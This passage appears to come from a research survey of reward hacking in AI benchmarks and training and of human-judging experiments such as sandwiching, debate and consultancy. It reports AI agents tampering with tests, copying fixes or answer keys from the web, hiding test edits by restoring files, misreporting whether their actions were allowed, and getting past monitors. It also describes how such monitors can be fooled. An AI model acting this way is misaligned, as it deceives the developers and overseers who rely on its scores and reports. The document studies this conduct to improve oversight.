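A hypothetical example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, and it succeeds honestly on three, fails honestly on three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if they are discarded and 70% if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so these tasks would be longer than the horizon in the first case, equal to it in the second and well below it in the third.

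METR considers none of the three figures robust. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting those runs as successes gave an estimate far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The standard method, which counts them as failures, gives the most plausible number, close to that of Claude Opus 4.6 according to Transformer. But it may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would make the estimate too high.

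METR still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account, but METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

In this case, reviewers had recognised much of the cheating. But knowing that a result is false does not reveal what the true result would have been, so better detection alone would not have made the measurement valid.

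### Whether monitors and agents reveal the cheating

Nobody can read every line that a coding agent writes, so developers increasingly use other models to look for cheating. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 the records of successful cheats. The models caught 86 to 89% of the cheats on the contest problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, where the code is spread over many files, Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57 to 65%.

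Some of the cheats the monitor missed came with a plausible excuse. One task was to make Django use a database's new option names instead of its outdated ones, but the altered test required the old name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and described this as preserving "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. A busy human reviewer might well have accepted the explanation too, but the researchers did not test this.

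An easier check is to ask the agent. After each run, Ghosh asked the model for a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. The model named the special case it had added in all 55 cheats. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned the special case in none of 52 cheats, mostly because they wrote no message to the user. A monitor that read only the final reports caught all 55.

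AISI had much less success with its cybersecurity tests. Every model it examined tried to cheat in some runs, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the exercise. When researchers asked the models about this afterwards, they did not always acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often mentioned the action but said the rules allowed it.

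The two studies tested different models on different behaviour. A special case in a short function is easy to describe, and Ghosh invited a full account without implying that anything was wrong. AISI asked about prohibited or suspicious actions during a long exercise in which some hacking was part of the task. An agent may also report an action accurately but be mistaken, or misleading, about whether the rules permitted it. Self-reports are therefore more useful for learning what an agent did than for deciding whether to accept the result.

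o3 sometimes classified its own behaviour correctly. After it had proposed the timing trick on the graphics task, METR asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. On other tasks, it reliably answered that its exploits were what the user wanted.

Models' written reasoning also doesn't always reveal cheating. In Thaman's benchmark, models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, usually by saying that the shortcut was more efficient. AISI found that models often wrote nothing about the cheating action in their reasoning, and that some considered whether it would be cheating and then went ahead.

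Some tampering leaves no visible traces, although METR takes some comfort from how overt GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet 5.5 disabled the impossible test, ran the remaining tests and then restored the original file. A reviewer who compared the files before and after the run would have found the tests unchanged. Ghosh found the edits only because a program outside the agent's reach had recorded every command.

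## Exploits that went unnoticed at first

In most of the tampering experiments, researchers knew where the loophole was and watched whether a model would use it. In ordinary training and testing, developers mainly see a score, and they tend to believe it unless something looks wrong. In several cases, people accepted a score for days, weeks or longer before somebody found that the model had earned part of it through a shortcut.

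### Shortcuts in training runs

During reinforcement learning, a model makes far more attempts than its developers can read. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that they caught coding hacks in training by monitoring the models' written reasoning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints some of the passages. In one, the model wrote that the tests only call the main function and check what it returns, so for an empty input it could report success without doing the work. In another, it wrote a plan to make an analysis function worthless and have the verification function always return true.

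Both tricks got past the evaluator that was used, but not the best one available, since a programmer who read the code would probably have spotted them. The tricks were easy to find because the models were open about them, but Rogero adds that penalising a model for thinking about such tricks can teach it to hide those thoughts and keep hacking.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen language models, gives a fuller account of a training run. The model had to repair real software projects and was rewarded if the tests passed at the end. The team had already closed the loopholes it knew about by deleting later versions of each project, which might contain the fix, and cutting off network access wherever the task did not need it.

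An automated review still found shortcuts. In about 4% of attempts, the model retrieved material containing the existing solution, and 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall. Attempts in which it tampered with the tests passed 47% of the time. Training would therefore seem to favour copying over tampering, but a model may tamper mostly on tasks it cannot solve, which would lower the pass rate for tampering even if tampering helped.

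In a run without further safeguards, the pass rate stayed high, but a growing share of the passes came from shortcuts, and the rate of success without shortcuts fell sharply late in training. The team then added a monitor that read the record of each attempt and reduced the reward when it detected a shortcut.

| Average over three versions of SWE-bench | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
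|---|---|---|
| Passed, using a recognised shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed, with no recognised shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The bottom row is the sum of the other two and the figure developers normally look at. By that measure, the model trained without the monitor is almost eight points better, though it did far less of the work itself.

The monitor's success is harder to judge, because the same monitor counted the shortcuts. Training had penalised the model for shortcuts on the monitor's list, and any shortcut missing from the list counted as an honest pass. The Qwen team anticipated this and had a reviewing agent search a sample of attempts for new shortcuts after each stage of training. The team then added the recurring ones, which the monitor had missed, to the list.

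The team found a different exploit when it trained models to build web pages. A language model judged the pages from their code and screenshots, and the trained models raised their scores by writing longer and longer code. Output length stayed stable when the judge instead assessed recordings of the pages in use.

In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) describe a training run at Poolside, a company that builds coding models. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, jumped by 20% to about 64%. That would have put it first on the public ranking, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not changed.

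The model had been finding the solutions in the projects' stored history. Someone had publicly reported this loophole in SWE-bench Pro the year before, but it was still open. After Poolside closed it, reviewers who read sample runs found the model searching for the original projects on GitHub, where most open-source code is kept. When the team blocked GitHub, agents turned to web archives and package registries, though not always successfully.

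Adams and colleagues also describe a case they hesitate to call cheating. For a graphics task, an agent looked up a well-known small program that solved a similar problem and used it as inspiration. Programmers routinely do this, and doing it well is part of the skill a benchmark ought to measure.

Poolside caught the first exploit within days, but largely because it raised the score so much. A gain of two points would have looked like ordinary progress. People and reviewing agents found the later exploits only because they were reading the runs by then.

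Some exploits are hard to notice even though they are visible in the outputs. Rogero reports that several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Models learned the habit, and OpenAI used some of their outputs to train later models, which reinforced it. A rater who judges one answer at a time has no reason to object to a goblin, because the fault appears only when someone compares many answers.

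Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in production coding environments, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, raises a different worry about detection. The researchers deliberately gave a model information about possible hacks, then trained it in environments from Anthropic's real training where they knew hacks would work. They did not train it to misbehave in other ways, but according to Rogero, learning to hack drastically increased deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research.

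Because the researchers supplied the knowledge, their study is weak evidence of how often hacking arises on its own. It is more useful for showing how later checks can miss bad behaviour. RLHF removed the behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the finished model only in conversation would have wrongly concluded that the problem was gone.

### A hundredfold speed-up

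Developers can usually correct a mistake in training before anyone else relies on it, but a mistake in a published result has already got past the people who published it. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrites machine-learning code into kernels, small programs that run directly on a graphics processor. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, the standard software for such work.

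Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated. The system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. By 24 February, the company had acknowledged this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company's own testing had missed the problem, which outsiders found in less than a month. They could check the claim because they had access to the kernels, which they would not have had if the company had published only a score.

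Sakana's researchers later measured how much such loopholes can affect results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the usual benchmark for this work. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the flawed tasks. Some of the kernels that used loopholes had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster than the original code.

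Most of the flaws were mundane. For example, a checker has to allow for small rounding differences, so a program that computes nothing may pass if the correct outputs are all close to zero. On other tasks, the output hardly varied between random inputs. METR had already identified about 40 of KernelBench's 250 tasks as problematic. Some of the excluded tasks compared the kernels with needlessly slow code, which would make even a legitimate kernel look impressive, so not all of the drop from 3.13 to 1.49 reflects cheating.

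Lange and colleagues also tuned language models to recognise faulty kernels from their code. On sets of 30 kernels, half of them correct, the models were right 73 to 82% of the time, depending on the type of fault. Their discrimination was therefore between 0.46 and 0.64, which is high enough to help filter out bad candidates before a slower hardware test but too low to replace it.

### Answers left in the repository

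Each task in SWE-bench and its successors comes from a real bug that programmers have since fixed. The agent receives a copy of the project from before the fix. These copies include the project's history in Git, a tool that stores every version of the code. In many of them, the history also included later versions, so the fix was in the folder the agent was working in.

SWE-bench appeared in 2023. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026), published by the coding company Cursor, cites a 2025 report from Meta among earlier evidence that answers could leak. The maintainers have since removed the later repository history and made further repairs in early 2026. The flaw had survived a review in which 93 professional developers screened SWE-bench to produce its Verified version (Yao, Wang and colleagues, *TESTJACK*, 2026). Those developers were judging the tasks and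 the tests, which did not require them to consider what else an agent might find in the folder.

The repair also left older copies in circulation, and Cursor was still using some of them. SWE-bench Pro, a separate benchmark, had the same weakness. OpenAI had encouraged developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, and it reports that the best models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

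Jain's team built an auditing agent to find out how much of such a score came from looking up the answer. The auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. It saw the problem and everything Claude did, but not whether the attempt had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The most common method, used in 57% of all attempts, was to find the corrected code on the public web and reproduce it almost word for word. In 9%, Claude took the fix from the project's history.

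The team then repeated the tests with the history removed and almost all network access closed.

| Benchmark and model | Ordinary set-up | History and web closed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
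| SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The drop in Opus 4.8's score is a better guide to how far the benchmark overstated its ability than the 63% figure, which measures how often it looked up the answer to a task it passed. If the model passed 87.1% of the tasks and looked up the answer in 63% of those cases, it did so for about 55% of all tasks. Had it been unable to solve any of these itself, its score would have fallen to about 32% in the closed set-up. It fell to 73%, so the model could apparently have solved around three-quarters of them without help.

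The overstatement is still large enough to distort comparisons. On the Multilingual version, Opus 4.8 appeared to lead Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points. In the closed set-up, it led by 6 points, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappeared.

Opus 4.6 had the same opportunities and gained almost nothing from them. Anyone who compared Opus 4.6's scores in the two set-ups would have concluded that the loophole was harmless. The benchmark became misleading later, though its tasks hadn't changed, because newer models started to look for the answers.

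Jain's results need some caution, because closing the network may also prevent legitimate uses, such as reading documentation, and Jain does not report how often the auditor was wrong. The size of the gap also depended on the prompt, and telling the model to keep working without stopping led to more hacking attempts. Cursor has a commercial interest, since it sells a competing model and promotes its own private benchmark. But it also reported that its own model had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, which makes its account more credible. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) provides independent support. It describes a corrected version of the benchmark, built by researchers at Chinese universities and a Shanghai laboratory, on which one leading model lost 21.48 points.

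### An answer key on the web

BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts by searching the web, so the model needs web access during the test. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported a score of 83.97%, after running an automated search for cheating and removing what it found.

In March, Anthropic reported that the model had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, looked for the answer key online and tried to decode it. Rogero counts two successful attempts and sixteen failures. An improved detection system also found unintended solutions that the original had missed, and the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the corrections. Anthropic marked three more answers as wrong for a single agent, which lowered its best score to 83.73%. For a version with several agents working together, the improved system flagged 11 problems.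 Anthropic reran these with the leaks removed, and the agents still solved eight, so that score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

The exploit went unnoticed for about a month and made almost no difference to the result, but it suggests that checks for cheating can miss cases even when every run is recorded. Anthropic had looked for cheating before publication, and a better search of the same runs later found cases it had missed. In February, it also had to correct another benchmark score after the improved search flagged three more cases.

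### Incidents that might survive a closer look

All of these exploits were recognisable as soon as someone looked in the right place. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the best available collection of cases in which looking there might not have revealed the problem. It lists 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and did something deceptive, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

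METR adds that no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident if someone had applied it. But an incident in which an agent did defeat the monitoring would be much less likely to reach the catalogue, and METR says it cannot rule out far more severe cases that companies did not report or did not catch. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of a model, disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR thinks the monitors would have caught this almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which correspond to a model's written reasoning.

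METR chose 18 of the 44 incidents from more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations because they looked the most interesting. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from a post by OpenAI, so companies that publish more about their models' misbehaviour supply more of the entries. Because the incidents were selected this way, five out of 44 is not a rate of deception.

Operators can also miss misbehaviour that is unsubtle and prolonged. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal software systems for over two months, and OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July 2026. OpenAI patched the flaws and continued training, and soon afterwards the agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks.

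### Estimating what nobody found

A list of known exploits cannot include the undiscovered ones, so the rate of detected cheating is only a minimum. If a reviewer correctly identifies cheating in 5% of runs, the true rate could still be 6% or 50%. The known cases are also unrepresentative, because exploits are easier to discover when they produce an implausible score, leave a plain trace in a log or crash a server.

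The rate an investigator reports therefore depends on how hard they looked. Yao and colleagues examined 4,487 attempts that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, their system looked for a requirement the tests did not cover and wrote a new test for it. A failure on the new test counted only if the benchmark's own reference solution passed it. By this standard, 1,545 of the passes (34.4%) were false, and the overall success rate fell from 50.6% to 33.2%.

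In one example, the program had to produce a compressed file smaller than another one. The official test compared only the lengths, so the agent cut off the end of the file, which made it shorter but unreadable. Most of the false passes may be less blatant, since the total includes agents that simply overlooked a requirement. A more limited version of the same search, which examined a random sample of attempts closely and reused the resulting tests on the others, found only 72.4% as many false passes on three of the benchmarks, so using it alone would have produced a lower rate for the same attempts.

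Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. Their usual method, capture-recapture, can help here too. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and count how many fish in a second catch have marks.

In an invented example, a developer checks a large set of runs for cheating in two independent ways. The first check flags 40 runs, the second flags 30, and 20 runs are on both lists. If every flag is correct, the developer knows of 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 cheating runs. The second check found 20 of the 40 runs that the first had found, which is half. If it finds half of all cheating runs, then its 30 are half of the total:

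Estimated total = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

About 10 cheating runs have therefore escaped both checks.

| | Second check flags it | Second check misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First check flags it | 20 | 20 |
| First check misses it | 10 | about 10 (estimated) |

The calculation assumes that the second check is as likely to find a run that the first check missed as one that the first check caught. Suppose there are 100 cheating runs, and in 40 of them the model used a trick that neither check can recognise. The checks perform as before on the other 60, finding 40 and 30 runs, with 20 found by both. The developer again calculates a total of 60 and believes that 10 runs escaped, but 50 did.

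When some runs are easier for both checks to catch, the two lists overlap more than they would by chance. The formula divides by this overlap, so the estimate is too low. A complete blind spot is the extreme case. If the two checks tend to catch different tricks, or if they flag honest runs by mistake, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

With reward hacking, shared blind spots are probably the greater danger. Developers build their checks around exploits they have already seen, which Adams and colleagues describe as a fundamental limit of the automated judges that Poolside uses. Two checks based on similar language models may also make similar mistakes. The four judges in the meta-evaluation experiment, for example, mostly accepted the same faulty reasoning. Anthropic's two searches for cheating would also be a poor basis for an estimate, because the second was an improved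 version of the first and could share its blind spots.

Checks that use different kinds of evidence, such as the code, the network log and a rerun in a closed environment, are less likely to all miss the same exploit. Developers can also plant opportunities to hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* proposes testing how well "canaries", easily hackable problems placed in an evaluation set, reveal that a model has started to hack. Developers know exactly what to look for in a canary and how many chances the model had to exploit it. But they learn only about the hacks they thought to plant, and a model that takes an easy shortcut may behave differently when the only shortcut available is hard to find.

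## Sandwiching experiments: non-experts judging with a model's help

Audits and planted exploits help only if the people reading the results can recognise a wrong answer. On many tasks most people can't do this without help, and developers may have to rely on such people as raters once models know more than the raters do. A model might be able to help them, even one that nobody fully trusts. To test how well this works, researchers have taken questions with known answers, hidden the answers from the people judging, and given those people an adviser.

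### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed such experiments as practice for supervising models that surpass everyone. She was interested in "fuzzy" tasks, which have no simple automatic measure of success. A Go program can learn from its wins and losses even if no person understands its moves, but health advice has no such score. GPT-3 had absorbed far more about illness than a typical Reddit user, yet it tended to imitate the advice of a random internet user. To improve that advice, someone had to judge which answers were good, and that person might know less about medicine than GPT-3 had absorbed.

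Sandwiching puts the model between non-experts and experts. The non-experts want the task done well but can't do it reliably themselves. The model has most of the necessary knowledge but doesn't use it reliably. The experts can do the task, but they take part only at the end, when they check the non-experts' results. In the medical case, lay people would try to get sound advice from a model without consulting a doctor or a textbook, and doctors would then grade the advice. Cotra agreed with a commenter that no data from the experts should be used in training.

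On such a task, an expert can tell good answers from bad ones much better than a non-expert working alone, so the experiment measures how much of that gap the model's help can close. The experiment depends on the expert's verdict, so researchers cannot use it on tasks that even the best available evaluator fails to judge correctly.

Cotra thinks that if the same methods let non-experts match experts in many subjects, without drawing on the experts' knowledge, they stand a good chance of still working when no expert is available for comparison. That is plausible if the two situations are hard for similar reasons. They may not be, because an expert at the edge of a field may need knowledge that nobody has yet, whereas a lay person struggling with a medical question lacks knowledge that other people already have.

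Another commenter thought people had faced this problem for centuries before AI. When a business owner hires a lawyer to write a contract, the owner can't judge the drafting and the lawyer doesn't know what the business needs. Despite that long experience, the commenter expected an owner with legal training to get a much better contract.

Experts and novices are expensive to recruit, but as a third commenter pointed out, researchers can turn almost anyone into a non-expert by withholding time or information. Much of the later work used this method, which is cheap and gives a reliable answer key. However, a judge who could find the right answer by reading the source differs from one who could not understand it.

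### People with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first test of the proposal, using two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. The first, MMLU, consists mostly of practice exam questions, from high-school to professional level. Participants could take as long as they liked on these but could not search the web. The second was QuALITY, with the five-minute limit on stories of about 5,000 words. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF to be helpful. Participants could ask it anything and could reset the conversation to remove its earlier answers from its context.

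Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the assistant and then another 100 without it. The researchers dropped the participant who scored best without the assistant on each task, because both had outperformed the model and so did not count as non-experts. They acknowledge that this made it harder to observe cases where the assistant failed to help.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
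|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting tried | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, combined vote | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90% | 94% |

People with the assistant did better than people alone or the model alone. On QuALITY, they asked it for quotations and searched the story to see whether these were real. On MMLU, where they had no text to check, they asked about individual facts before mentioning the question, or asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question after a reset.

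They also became much more confident. Their average confidence rose from 38% to 75% on QuALITY, close to their accuracy, and from 54% to 80% on MMLU, above their accuracy. The combined vote had 99% confidence on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions and 89 of the 100 QuALITY questions, and it was right on 81% and 88% of these. So about 16 of the 22 wrong MMLU answers and 11 of the 14 wrong QuALITY answers had 99% confidence. The voting formula probably exaggerates the problem, because it multiplies the four people's probabilities as if they were independent, although all four had questioned the same model. Still, a developer who kept only the most confident answers as training data would have kept most of the errors.

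In one MMLU question, a participant had to identify which style of leadership got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment. The correct answer was authoritarian leadership. The participant questioned the assistant in three separate conversations, as the researchers recommended. The assistant's answer in the second was that democratic leadership got the most work out of people, and in the third, that authoritarian leadership was the least effective at motivating them. The participant chose democratic leadership. Resetting the conversation can reveal inconsistent answers, but this assistant made roughly the same mistake each time.

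The gain in accuracy does not prove that people could tell when the assistant was wrong. Suppose that a person either knows an answer or guesses among the four options. Someone who scores 57% must know about 43% of the answers and guess a quarter of the rest correctly. If that person defers to the model whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions too, the pair will score

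0.43 + (0.57 × 0.57) ≈ 0.75

This closely matches what Bowman and colleagues observed on MMLU, yet the imaginary person's approval carries no information on the questions where they defer. The match may be a coincidence, because the assumptions are crude. The same calculation gives 72% for QuALITY, somewhat below the observed 77%, and participants in that task did have a text to check the model against.

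Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the original records in *Confirmation bias* and found signs of such deference. On MMLU, participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination exposed the model's errors, longer conversations might be expected to end in correct answers more often. However, the pattern does not show that asking was useless, because people probably ask more about hard questions. On QuALITY, the number of messages made no difference.

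If deference explains much of the gain, the method will help less as models improve. The person and model together do better than the model alone only because the person knows some things the model doesn't, so a model that knew everything the person did would gain nothing from working with them.

### Advisers who may argue for the wrong answer

The assistant model in Bowman and colleagues' experiment made mistakes, but nobody had told it to mislead people. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared two formats in which an adviser has to argue for an assigned answer, whether it is right or wrong.

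In consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser who defends one of two answers. The adviser is equally likely to be defending the right answer or the wrong one, and the judge isn't told which. In debate, two advisers defend opposite answers and can attack each other's claims. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems, on the theory that the honest adviser wins as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

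The judge in this experiment was handicapped because only the advisers could read the story that the questions were about. The stories were science fiction from the hardest part of QuALITY. A debater's turn could contain 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software marked genuine quotations, so an adviser could mislead by quoting selectively but could not pass off an invented passage as real. By the end of an average debate, the judge had seen 3.5% of the story. In 91% of debates, the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%, so discrimination started close to zero.

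Nineteen people at New York University, including 12 members of its debate team, acted as both advisers and judges. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the adviser, but the judges were always human. The discrimination figures follow from the accuracies because about half of the defended answers were right.

| Advisers and format | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.48 |
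| People, debate | 154 | 84% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | 0.56 |

Even a single adviser who defends a wrong answer half the time is much better than none, if the judge can ask questions and trust the quotations. Human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, and the overall figure implies that judges believed honest consultants about 88% of the time. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges reached the right answer 87% of the time when it defended the wrong one, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one, perhaps because its false arguments were clumsy enough to give it away, while its honest arguments didn't fully remove the suspicion that it was lying.

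The judges' confidence was a weakness here too. They received a score for each session:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally assigns to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge extends the session. A judge who stops at once with 50% on each answer scores −1. One who extends the session twice and ends up 90% sure scores about −0.25 if right and −3.4 if wrong, so confident errors lower the score sharply.

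Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, while those who questioned human consultants averaged −1.24. By this measure, the second group would have done better by claiming 50% confidence at the start. The penalty for extra rounds lowered their average by at most 0.2. Someone who was right 74% of the time and always claimed exactly 74% confidence would have averaged −0.83 before that penalty, so misplaced confidence probably lowered the judges' average about as much as the extra rounds did.

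In about half of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. In debate, the opponent can supply that evidence, and wrong verdicts usually had other causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater had missed something useful in the story, and in a third, the judge had ended the debate too soon, before anyone could reply.

Michael and colleagues conclude that as advisers become more skilled, debate should work better and consultancy worse. Consistent with this, accuracy with human advisers instead of GPT-4 was higher in debate (84% versus 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%), but neither difference was statistically significant. The only significant difference was between debate and consultancy with human advisers (p = 0.04), and that comparison was imperfect because the researchers added consultancy partway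 through the project, when the mix of participants had changed.

Khan and colleagues (2024) have since studied the question with language models of different strengths as advisers, and found that debate worked better than consultancy. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. So there is reasonably good evidence that consultancy gets worse with a more skilful adviser, at least when the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

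*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gives some evidence on subjects where, unlike with fictional stories, judges already have opinions. It reports that people who judged debates about COVID-19 claims reached the right verdict 70.1% of the time, and that debate did better than consultancy with every type of judge. Language models role-playing particular kinds of people did significantly better than the real people, but they may have already known some of the facts, so their advantage doesn't necessarily mean that they followed the arguments better.

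### When the judge knows that the model is usually right

A judge who always believes a consultant of this kind will be right half the time. Most assistants are right far more often than that, so people who believe them usually get the right answer, and people know this. In open consultancy, the model argues for whichever answer it selects. Recchia and colleagues used this more realistic arrangement in two studies and told participants that the model was usually but not always correct.

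The researchers chose topics that few participants would know anything about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5, spending about seven minutes per question. The researchers picked each participant's four questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three correctly. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer.

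Participants scored 55% alone and 71% afterwards, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always copying the model's direct answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the difference in improvement between the groups was not significant.

Participants scored slightly below the 75% they would have got by copying every answer from the model, but their approval still carried a little information about which answers were correct. Copying every answer would give a discrimination of zero. The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, one per participant, and participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of them, so they failed to reject about 62% of the wrong answers. Their overall accuracy implies that they accepted about 82% of the right ones, which gives a discrimination of about 0.2. If their unaided guesses were equally good whether the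 model was right or wrong, they had started at about 0.1.

Some of that information came from the model. In 20 of the 72 cases, it supported the right answer in the conversation, although it had answered the same question wrongly before the experiment. In 40 others, participants noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In the remaining 12, some participants learned nothing useful and others seemed to have pressed the wrong button. Recchia and colleagues doubt that catching contradictions will work on a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

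Reading both arguments made participants more accurate specifically when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), with no detectable loss when it was right. That matters more than a gain in overall accuracy when a judge's approval is used to train a model. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the same participants' stated probabilities were further from the truth on a standard measure.

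The second study addressed several possible reasons for poor judgement. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks and could earn $840 or more. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were again right 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4. For a Lojban translation, for instance, the list suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two words that determined the answer.

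| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer, then web search | about half of 106 | 74% |
| The same, with a list of research questions | about half of 106 | 73% |
| Web search only, no AI | 10 | 73% |

The list did not help. Among the first 67 participants, those who received it did significantly worse. That disadvantage disappeared in the second wave of 39, after the researchers changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each right answer. Experts considered only about 40% of the suggested research questions likely to be productive, so the study may be better evidence about weak guidance than about guidance in general.

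More worryingly, after spending their 20 minutes searching, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong, and the bonus did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a participant who confirms a few of them may feel surer of the conclusion.

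That explanation is plausible but not proven. Web pages on surgery or contract law may mislead a novice who has never seen the model's answer, and the study did not randomly assign anyone to search without seeing it. The ten people who worked without AI joined separately and are too few for a firm comparison. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. So at least some non-experts could find most of the answers within the limits of the study. The researchers tried to teach this skill to GPT-4o by training it on 72 recorded sessions from the two best searchers, but it did no better than when they simply asked it the questions.

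Confirmation bias could affect a judge even if they never see the model's answer. An evaluator who knows that a system is excellent at nearly everything may guess what it would answer and favor that answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that this could affect people who must decide whether a powerful model's claims about its own trustworthiness are true.

In 2025, they knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model of the time in which a more elaborate method had beaten open consultancy. Their own adviser models date from 2023, and newer models are more accurate and more persuasive. Greater accuracy makes deferring to them a better strategy, and greater persuasiveness makes their errors harder to spot, so neither change gives much reason to expect that human judges now do better.

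### Advisers trained on the judge's approval

Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, since a single non-expert has to evaluate an adviser who may be lying on purpose. It is milder than RLHF in one respect, because their consultants had only a few months of occasional practice, while a training run produces many thousands of answers and reinforces whatever wins approval. The researchers accept that their debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that only much stronger optimisation would reveal.

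Training could make a large difference. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, discrimination fell to about zero or below after training, even though the evaluators could consult the passage. The comparison is loose, because those evaluators had little time and could not question the model. Still, it suggests that a discrimination of 0.48 or 0.68 measures how well help works before training has adapted the model's errors to the judge.

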